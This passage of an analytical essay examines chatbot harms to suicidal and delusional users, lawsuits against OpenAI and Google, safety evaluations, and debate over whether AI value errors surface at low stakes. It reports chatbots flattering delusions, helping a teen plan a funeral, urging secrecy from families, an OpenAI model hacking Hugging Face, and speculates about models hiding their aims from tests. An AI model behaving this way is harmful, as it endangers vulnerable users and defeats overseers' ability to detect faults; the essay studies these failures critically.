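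The woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's threats says she had reported him to the company and warned that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions. She says OpenAI called her report serious and promised to act, but never followed up. After she sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing her claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her account is right, the person at risk had told OpenAI about the danger, so the company didn't have to search millions of conversations to find it.

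## Did the corrections work?

OpenAI made most of its changes for vulnerable users in the year after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. Its newer models behave much better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests and in most independent ones. But chatbots still often fail to act on indirect signs of danger, and some companies' products do far worse than others.

### What OpenAI changed

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described how parental controls would work. A parent links accounts with a child aged 13 or over by email invitation. ChatGPT then follows stricter rules for the child by default. The parent can switch off memory and chat history, and gets an alert if OpenAI's software detects acute distress. These controls help only parents who know about the chatbot and suspect that it could be dangerous, and Juliana Peralta's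 mother did not.

OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through the context before it answers. A router can make this switch when it detects signs of acute distress, whichever model the user has chosen. OpenAI says reasoning models apply its safety rules more consistently. But the router has to detect the danger first, and OpenAI's moderation software failed to detect it in the last image Raine uploaded. Allan Brooks was often elated by his discoveries, so he might not have looked distressed.

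Withdrawing GPT-4o proved difficult. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Olson's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* quotes people who complained of "losing a friend overnight". OpenAI soon let users choose between models again and did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. The users most attached to a model may be the ones it puts most at risk, and they are also the most likely to object to losing it. Their distress was a good reason to withdraw the model gradually, since two of the teenagers in the Character.AI cases reached a crisis after losing access.

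GPT-5's cooler tone did not make it safer in every way. Olson reports that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face tried more than 350 prompts on it and found that, when users shared vulnerabilities, it suggested talking to a person half as often as o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that adults could soon name a trusted contact for it to notify if the user seemed to need support. OpenAI released the feature in May, but it is optional, and someone as private about her despair as Sophie Rottenberg might never have named anyone. In August the company launched a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, according to Naharnet's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

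### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks a question that would be harmless from anyone else. A model that sees only Thursday's chat has no evidence that the question is dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's remedy, safety summaries, in which a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

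OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on cases where signs of risk were spread across several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within a single long conversation, related changes improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates for these results or for its 65% figure from October 2025, so even a 50% improvement could leave most replies unsafe.

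The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not delusions or emotional dependence. Someone like Brooks, who never threatened anyone, would probably not trigger a note.

### Why OpenAI's figures for October 2025 differ

OpenAI's most detailed results concern an update to GPT-5 that it released on 3 October 2025. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote model answers or rated replies. It measured the update's effect in three ways.

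| Kind of conversation | Replies that met OpenAI's rules, by automated score (August GPT-5 → October GPT-5) | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

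The figures in the top row look inconsistent. The automated test's rise from 27% to 92% means failures fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, but clinicians found only a 39% reduction. One reason is that the automated test compared the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This can make a new model look safer even if it is no safer. Suppose two models each give a bad reply to a random 20% of prompts. If a tester collects only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 80%, although they are equally safe. This effect may explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%.

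The automated grader was a language model applying OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company had also used to train the new version. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the guidelines, but not that they are right. Clinicians are better placed to judge whether replies are good, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random, two of them will agree about 75% of the time, and their mistakes will hide part of any improvement. A true fall in bad replies from 50% to 10% would then appear as a fall from 50% to 22%, which is a 56% reduction instead of an 80% one.

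The clinicians' figure is the most useful for judging whether ChatGPT became safer than GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits. In hard conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the updated model gave about six undesired replies for every ten from GPT-4o, which suggests a real improvement with a good deal left to fix.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Its published results for such conversations cover users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, but most of what ChatGPT allegedly said to Brooks and much of what it said to Raine did not involve instructions.

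### What independent tests found

Later models were not steadily safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) repeated Ryan McBain's 30-question test, in which ChatGPT had directly answered questions about suicide in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time. GPT-5 did so 33.6% of the time in the new test, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, after the October update. Gemini 3 Flash and a DeepSeek model never answered these questions directly. A direct answer is not always harmful, but the rise of 45 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 shows that a new release can undo an improvement.

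*DelusionEval*, which replays real users' delusional conversations to newer models, found more progress. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 encouraged or facilitated harm less than 1% of the time. But when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, it actively discouraged harm only 63.2% of the time. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work.

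Long conversations remained a problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is compatible with OpenAI's 95% figure, because a model can reliably refuse to give instructions and still fail to discourage self-harm. Making GPT-5.4 reason for longer had no statistically clear effect on delusional behaviour, so extra reasoning alone may not be enough to make routing work.

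The differences between companies are larger than those between most versions. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six products through the public interfaces that customers use. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each with either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. Another model, GPT-5.4, searched the 960 conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying death or displacing human contact.

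| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. GPT-5.5 did better when the user had an explicit plan (10.0%) than when the user had only suicidal thoughts (23.3%). OpenAI's safeguards may respond mainly to explicit danger, which would explain the difference, but the researchers could not determine the cause. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got worse, from 65% to 100%.

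Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, but its results suggest that its characters remained unsafe for adults. Six experts reviewed the researchers' definitions of harmful behaviour, but a single OpenAI model did the scoring and may have been biased towards GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the wide gap between GPT-5.5 and the companion apps.

### Teenagers who hint, refuse or insist

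*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including several from late 2026, on simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions in which the teenager might disclose less, refuse outside help or argue when the chatbot set a limit. The 32,555 conversations lasted up to 20 exchanges. In half of them, the team told the model that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first and avoid encouraging dependence.

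The models failed 43.3% of the safety criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. Without it, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model failed a criterion if it failed in any of the roughly nine versions of a scenario, so 43.3% is not the share of replies that were bad. A model that failed 5% of versions at random would fail at least one of nine about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹).

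The instruction helped much more with some problems than with others.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or not addressing it | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

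Telling a model what to avoid is easier than getting it to detect a hint and follow up on it. Many of the improved replies also met the criteria only in part.

Models sometimes failed even when they had identified the risk. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine models produced before replying. When a model missed the risk, 66% of its replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it also planned every step. Occasionally a model identified the risk and deliberately left out a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One model's reasoning read, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it."

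This looks more like a value error than a lack of ability, because the model identified the risk and then put the user's immediate wishes first. However, a good counsellor also respects a refusal up to a point, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what produced its reply. Arguing had a similar effect. When teenagers pushed back against a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and by 9.9 with it.

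A language model played the teenagers, and no real adolescents checked whether they sounded right. Another model scored the replies, and it agreed only moderately well with the majority of clinicians on the 58 replies that allowed a direct comparison. Mock and colleagues also used APIs instead of the chat apps, so they did not test parental controls, safety summaries or the teenage version of ChatGPT. Those features could make the real product safer than the test suggests.

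### Harm alleged after the changes

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than six months after the October update. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. According to The San Francisco Focal, the suit alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that on the day he died it agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after his death. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on such suits. In the coordinated cases, it argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product.

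The announcement by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, doesn't say which model he was using. The firm expects the case to join the proceeding about GPT-4o, but OpenAI had retired that model from ChatGPT about two months before he died, so his last conversations were probably with a later one. If so, and if the allegations are accurate, a newer model responded badly to an explicit question about suicide, which the October update should have made less likely. The case isn't evidence against the safety summaries, which OpenAI announced three weeks after his death.

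Mathias's father says the family never worried about ChatGPT. They sued nearly six months after Mathias died, so the recognition lag was longer than in Raine's case, even though suicides linked to chatbots had been in the news for over a year. Tech Justice Law also filed suits for two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The announcement doesn't give dates for the psychosis, so their cases can't show whether the changes worked.

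A suit filed against Google on 2 November 2026 concerns a 13-year-old from North Carolina, called Emma in the court papers, who survived. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but she could still use AI Mode, the Gemini-powered chat in Google Search. Her parents allege that from December 2025 AI Mode convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her funeral and coached her to hide her distress. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them.

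The family's lawyers blame Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in the month Emma's heavy use began. The timing makes it a likely source of the replies but doesn't prove that it wrote all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint cites tests by the research group KORA in which this model handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. Yet in *Beyond Simulations*, the same model never directly answered the riskiest questions about suicide. That test used single, explicit questions, so a model could pass it and still respond badly to a teenager who talks to it every day.

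Emma's parents learned of the danger on 17 March 2026, when monitoring software on her school account flagged a document titled "Funeral". The software could flag that title without interpreting months of conversation. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) says the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and who then contacted the parents. The complaint also says Google's own products never issued an alert.

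### What the law makes companies report

Emma's parents are also suing under California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so a court may have to decide whether a search engine's AI Mode counts.

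From July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The law does not require them to report deaths. The office will publish the data, which will give outsiders a first regular measure of how often chatbots encounter people in crisis, but not of how often the chatbots answer badly. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, his conversations could have added 100 referrals to such a report without revealing anything about the other replies he received.

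New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are not talking to a person. It does not require annual figures. Liao and colleagues overlooked these two laws when they wrote in October 2026 that no mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots exist, though neither law sets a test that a chatbot must pass before release.

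In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harmful effects on children, before and after release. Their answers could show whether a company had seen warning signs that it never made public. But the companies have to give those answers only to the commission, which can decide how much to publish.

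## Do these cases refute the claim that errors show at low stakes first?

These errors should have been among the easiest to catch. The flattery was stored in plain text on the companies' servers, researchers had described sycophancy years earlier, and a simple test could have revealed at least its cruder forms. Yet the public learned what chatbots were writing to suicidal teenagers only after some of those teenagers had died. If people missed errors this visible, they can hardly count on catching subtler ones in time.

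Adam Raine's father, Matthew, made the same argument to a Senate subcommittee. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) recalled Sam Altman's TED remark about getting feedback at low stakes and asked, "Low stakes for who?"

The argument is overstated for delusions. OpenAI learned about them from living users and its own researchers, and acknowledged the problem three weeks before the Raines sued. The argument fits the suicide cases better, because most of them became public through a death.

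The cases refute the claim that errors show at low stakes first if "stakes" means what one person can lose and a value error contributed to at least one of the deaths. If "stakes" means what humanity can lose, the cases don't refute the claim, but they weaken the support for it because they count against two of its four premises.

### What the cases do to each premise

The cases support the premise that a weak system already acts on its wrong values. GPT-4o flattered people openly. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, see no long-term strategy in its behaviour. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), their online supplement to the book, points out that when ChatGPT captivates a hedge fund manager, it doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more.

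The second premise, that early harm is small or reversible, fails for anyone who died because of a chatbot's reply but holds for humanity.

These cases count most against the premise that people notice the harm and trace it to the system. Adam's parents got into his phone about a week after he died, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. "We only found out by chance," Raine told the senators. In the known cases, the public learned of the chatbot's role between a few weeks and 22 months after the death, although the conversations had been there to read all along.

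Developers corrected a good deal, as the fourth premise requires, but the stakes rose as they did so. The number of people using ChatGPT each week almost doubled between April 2025 and the following February, so a fault that harmed the same share of users would have harmed almost twice as many people. Altman expects the stakes to rise further. In The Singju Post's *Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025), a transcript of his TED interview, he says a mistake is "much higher stakes" once an AI can act on someone's computer.

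How far the cases should change anyone's mind depends on how many separate failures they represent. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two views. On the first, developers miss only 10% of visible value errors until serious harm has occurred, and on the second they miss 60%. After one miss, the probability of the second view rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%.$$

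A second, independent miss would raise it to 97%. But many of the 33 coordinated lawsuits stem from the same failure to notice what one company's models were doing, so they don't count as 33 separate misses. The failures at Chai, Character.AI, OpenAI and Google are closer to being separate, though not fully independent. The later companies have less excuse because they could have learned from the earlier cases.

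The calculation also leaves out the errors that developers caught. Faults that a company quietly fixes during testing don't make the news, so the public hears mostly about the ones it missed. Anthropic's work on blackmail, described in the first section, is one catch that became public. Nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were, so people who believe errors show at low stakes first can fairly argue that a handful of misses may be a small share of the total.

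### Were the deaths low-stakes warnings for humanity?

A defender can also accept that the deaths were terrible but argue that, for humanity, they were low-stakes warnings that led to corrections. This sounds callous, but the claim was always partly about avoiding a disaster nobody could recover from. Altman told the TED audience that society works out how to get technology right "with some big mistakes along the way".

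After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI similarly concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. The company promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when users in an A/B test like the new version. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them.

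Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would welcome more warnings of this kind. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote, only partly as a joke, that more such warnings before AI can take over "would be extremely useful". Another would rather discover a model's fault through its clumsy cheating than discover it three years later from a superintelligence.

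But a warning helps only if developers learn something that applies to the next problem too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI did. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he calls the decision to launch the April update a "five-alarm fire" and complains that OpenAI tests "for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". A new test for sycophancy probably won't catch whatever goes wrong next. When OpenAI conceded that its tests won't catch everything, he replied that this was already true and "later it will be far more true". He would give the company's expert testers a veto over launches. OpenAI has promised to block launches on their judgement, which comes fairly close to a veto if it keeps the promise under commercial pressure.

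*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts GPT-4o as the first of three "warning shots" from OpenAI. The other two are the garbled written reasoning of a model called o3 and an OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. If OpenAI had learned a general lesson from the first, one would expect fewer later ones, but the GPT-4o and Hugging Face failures are so different that learning from one might not have prevented the other. A commenter rejects the o3 example because there is too little evidence that OpenAI's training deliberately caused the garbled reasoning.

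Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned. John Pressman, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people don't take the warnings seriously enough partly because they don't know what happened inside the companies. OpenAI might have been careless, which better management could fix, or, worse in Pressman's view, it might have taken every reasonable precaution and failed anyway.

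Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in August 2025 that companies would find ways to make chatbot-induced psychosis rarer. They expected these fixes to suppress the visible symptoms without solving the underlying problem, which in their view is that training gives an AI different goals from those its developers want. The mixed results of the corrections so far roughly match this prediction. But their position is hard to test, because they count it as evidence for their view if the behaviour persists and not as evidence against it if the behaviour stops. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), AI developers whose critics say their work will destroy the world, question the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book more generally. A fairer test would be whether training against one kind of flattery also reduces kinds that nobody trained against, which would mean that developers are correcting more than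 symptoms.

Even if the warnings did benefit humanity, the people harmed had not volunteered, unlike participants in a drug trial, who know the drug might be harmful and agree to take the risk. Adam Raine's parents didn't know there was a risk.

### Did the error appear harmlessly first?

The April update seems to be a better defence of the claim. People posted absurd examples of ChatGPT's praise within days, and Altman called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On this account, the error did appear while the stakes were low, but the response to it failed.

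But Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine both died before the release of the update that people mocked. If sycophancy contributed to either death, it had already done serious harm by the time people joked about the update.

The same kind of reply could also be funny or dangerous depending on who received it. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, describes how ChatGPT told Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, that his theory of faster-than-light travel was one of the "most robust" ever proposed. A physicist who had typed in the same theory for fun would have laughed at the reply. According to Irwin's lawsuit, such flattery helped push him into a psychotic episode.

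Catching an error at low stakes therefore requires someone to see a harmless example and work out what the same reply would do to a more vulnerable person. That April, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody was harmed, but people could easily have seen how the affirmations might affect someone with a real eating disorder.

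People disagreed about what other signs meant. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, noticed that he was getting at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his inbox when the update came out. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, replied that it was not clear this was bad. Mowshowitz thought the increase might have been harmless if the new theories were as good as the old ones, but he was confident they were not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the episode one of the most important of the year and hoped it would be a wake-up call for the industry.

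The defence is right that harmless signs existed well before the deaths. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022, and OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. But the fourth premise is that developers respond to such signs in time. If they didn't, that premise failed, and anyone who uses the claim to justify releasing a model needs all four premises to hold.

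### Was it a value error at all?

Some of the failures may have come from the models' limited abilities. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and even a model with good values can fail to make sense of what a user wrote hundreds of messages earlier. If that fully explains the failures, the cases provide little evidence about errors in an AI's values, and the failures should disappear as models improve.

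Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an imaginary man called John. He agrees that it is wrong to inflame psychosis, and that telling people on the verge of it that they are geniuses uncovering secrets of the universe would do so. He then says exactly that to his friends on the verge of psychosis. John knows better, and nobody should give him great power, however helpful he is to everyone else. Chatbots can also explain why flattering a delusional user is wrong, yet some flatter such users anyway.

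The comparison assumes that John can tell which of his friends are close to psychosis. A chatbot may have learned the general rule but fail to recognise that it applies to this conversation, which would be a failure of ability. The tests with simulated teenagers in the previous section are better evidence, because a few models recognised a risk and still deliberately left out a step.

The subjects on which models flatter most also suggest that training is partly to blame. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic report on how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. Two subjects stood out for sycophancy, which appeared in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Users can check a sum much more easily than advice about a marriage, so their ratings of such advice mostly reflect whether they liked it. The pattern fits a model trained to please, though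 questions about marriages may also be harder to answer well.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that this kind of training is dangerous. He says a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may learn to cheat on them, which does little damage, but a model rewarded by users' reactions will learn to manipulate the users. Neon Vagabond's *On "ChatGPT Psychosis" and LLM Sycophancy* describes this as a structural problem with training on human approval that people knew about before 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models. If so, making models more capable won't by itself solve it.

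Most likely, training on approval taught the models to flatter, and long conversations weakened the safeguards that had limited the flattery. Which of the two contributed more hardly matters for the third premise, because nobody was reading the conversations. The problem would have taken just as long to recognize if every bad reply had come from confusion.

### Product design and commercial pressure

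Other critics think that blaming the AI's values excuses the company. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in an essay quoted in *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (jmason, 2025), complains that people in AI safety talked about an imaginary AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. He calls their blindness to "what harm might mean" unforgivable. In *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) ask whether Adam Raine's death was another preventable death.

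Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against addictive technology, blames competition between companies for Adam's death. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), she calls it "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance". The center attributes the harms in the seven later suits to "engagement-maximizing design tactics".

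The Raines' lawyers also blame deliberate design, while OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, quotes an employee who recalled that OpenAI planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The complaint also quotes OpenAI safety researchers who warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

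OpenAI asked for some of this behaviour. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its standing instructions to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." Three days later, after the complaints, the company replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". But the first version contained no instruction to agree with delusions, and the flattery continued in a milder form under the second. The instructions alone can't explain the behaviour, so some of it must have come from training.

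Commercial pressure and value errors can both be part of the explanation. Commercial pressure can explain why a company rewarded user approval and released the model quickly, and training explains how that reward produced replies that nobody at the company wrote or wanted. If OpenAI had wanted the flattery, it would not have been a value error. OpenAI's published rules forbade it, though a company's rules can differ from its real priorities.

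This reply also supports low-stakes discovery less than it first appears to. The fourth premise is about developers, so if they have a commercial reason to leave an error alone, that is a reason to doubt the premise. Altman argued at TED that the market favors safety. "A good product is a safe product," he said, because nobody will use an AI agent that might empty their bank account. That is convincing for bank accounts, since customers notice missing money, but many customers like flattery, and some protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away.

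In *AI Craziness Notes* (2025), Mowshowitz rejects Recht's suggestion that people must choose between present harms and future catastrophes. He points out that many of the people who warn most loudly about AI psychosis are also the most worried about extinction, and that work on one problem tends to help with the other. He also opposes Recht's proposal that chatbots end any conversation about suicide. He thinks this would protect companies from blame while abandoning people who may have nobody else to talk to, and would do nothing for users with delusions who aren't suicidal. He does think OpenAI "should have to answer for" what happened to Adam Raine.

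Product liability could strengthen the fourth premise by making companies pay for errors they leave in place. By April 2026, lawyers were advertising for more clients in such cases (Psychiatric Times, 2026), and the advertising may reveal hidden harms. But a family can sue only after tracing the harm to the chatbot, so liability depends on the premise that these cases damaged most. Liability also works poorly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

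### The user's own condition

The last reply is that these people were already ill. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks whether chatbots drive people crazy or just catch the attention of people who "were crazy already". *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. But he says they also occur in people without such problems, typically after many hours of use that crowd out time with other people, sleep and even meals.

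Fortune reported that the plaintiffs in the seven suits of November 2025 say ChatGPT harmed people with no earlier mental health issues. The Center for Humane Technology points out that several of them had been using ChatGPT before OpenAI made it more humanlike and validating in 2024. If someone used one version safely and fell ill while using the next, illness alone is a less satisfying explanation for the harm. It is still possible, though, because a first psychotic episode may happen to begin after a software update.

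OpenAI disputes the cause in the Raines' case, and more of the evidence may become public. According to OpenAI (2025), the family chose in December 2025 to keep only part of Adam's conversations under seal, and the company said it would follow the court's decision about the rest.

Doubt about each case doesn't add up to doubt about all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are ten disputed deaths and a 30% chance in each that the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied better. The chance that this is true of at least one is

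$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

The sum assumes that the cases are independent. But someone who believes that a chatbot's words never make the difference in such a decision would reject all ten for the same reason, along with any number of similar cases. That is a strong claim to make about conversations that went on for hours a day.

If the users' conditions explained every outcome, no death would count against the second premise. The cases would still count against the third, because the chatbots behaved badly towards ill people for months before anyone noticed. Those conditions also help to explain the delay, since a family has less reason to suspect a chatbot when the user was already ill.

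### Would a more capable system be harder to catch?

An essay in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The story of AI might be this* asks "what hope do we have" of controlling an AI more capable than any human if companies can't reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself. The inference from chatbots to more capable AI is sound only if the companies were trying to prevent such responses. Character.AI had no helpline pop-up when Sewell Setzer died, so his case is better evidence of neglect than of an unsolvable problem.

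Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger example in the months after April 2025, when OpenAI was under heavy criticism and trying to reduce sycophancy, but flattery continued. Even then, the company wasn't trying as hard as it could, since it reportedly accepted some flattery to keep a model version's gains in other abilities. Nobody knows how quickly a developer willing to give up such gains could have solved the problem. A company under competitive pressure may be no more willing to give them up when its systems are more powerful.

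The developers' servers held complete transcripts of the conversations. But the chatbots allegedly encouraged Adam Raine and a 13-year-old known as Emma to keep secrets from their families. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death, and Google is reviewing the claims about Emma. If the allegations are true, the chatbots cut these users off from the people most likely to notice the problem, which would delay its discovery even without any plan to avoid detection.

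A system that deliberately concealed its aims would be harder to catch, because its transcripts would look fine. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* expects such a system to show fewer and fewer problems as it becomes more capable and better at recognising tests, "until a critical moment". A falling rate of bad behaviour would then be ambiguous, because passing a test can't distinguish a concealing model from a well-behaved one if both pass equally often. The chatbot cases show that people can be slow to act even on evidence that nobody has hidden, but they can't show how likely a system is to conceal its aims.

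In another respect, future failures might be easier to notice than these harms, which were scattered across private homes. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week, and people eventually trace one case in 50 to the chatbot. With 100,000 users, it harms one person every ten weeks, and the first traceable case occurs after almost ten years on average. With 500 million users, it harms 500 people a week, including ten whose cases people will eventually trace. If tracing takes five months, the chatbot will have harmed almost 11,000 people before the first case becomes public. People would therefore learn almost nothing about a rare, private harm like this from a small release, and would learn about it from a large one only after many users had suffered.

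With real chatbots too, whether faults come to light depends on how many people use the chatbot. According to a commenter on the same essay, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was more sycophantic than any released version of GPT-4o, but few people used it. Mowshowitz notes that a DeepSeek model did worst in one test with simulated delusional users, yet he had heard no reports of harm from it. So the faults that come to light are not necessarily the worst.

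An accident that harmed 500 people in one afternoon would make the news immediately, and investigators would look for a single cause. The hacking of Hugging Face is closer to that kind of failure. A hacked company has security staff and its own records, so it can find out what happened more easily than a grieving family can. But a failure large enough to notice easily may already have done too much damage to count as low-stakes, and a system capable of concealment would have reason to avoid any conspicuous failure it couldn't get away with.

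Errors could also become harder to correct, even if nothing is concealed. Mowshowitz describes an essay by Adele Lopez about chatbot "personas" that lead users to start websites and forums, campaign for AI rights and help more such personas to appear. Lopez found that GPT-4o did this most effectively, and that people attached to such personas were prominent in the protests that made OpenAI bring the model back. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, recalls arguing ten years earlier that an AI trained on human approval might produce a "memetic supervirus", an idea that spreads extremely well from person to person. Kosoy doesn't think that has happened, but finds it a little less far-fetched now. Mowshowitz finds it partly comforting that nobody planned any of this or designed GPT-4o to defend itself, but less comforting that it happened while AI's capabilities were "still poor".
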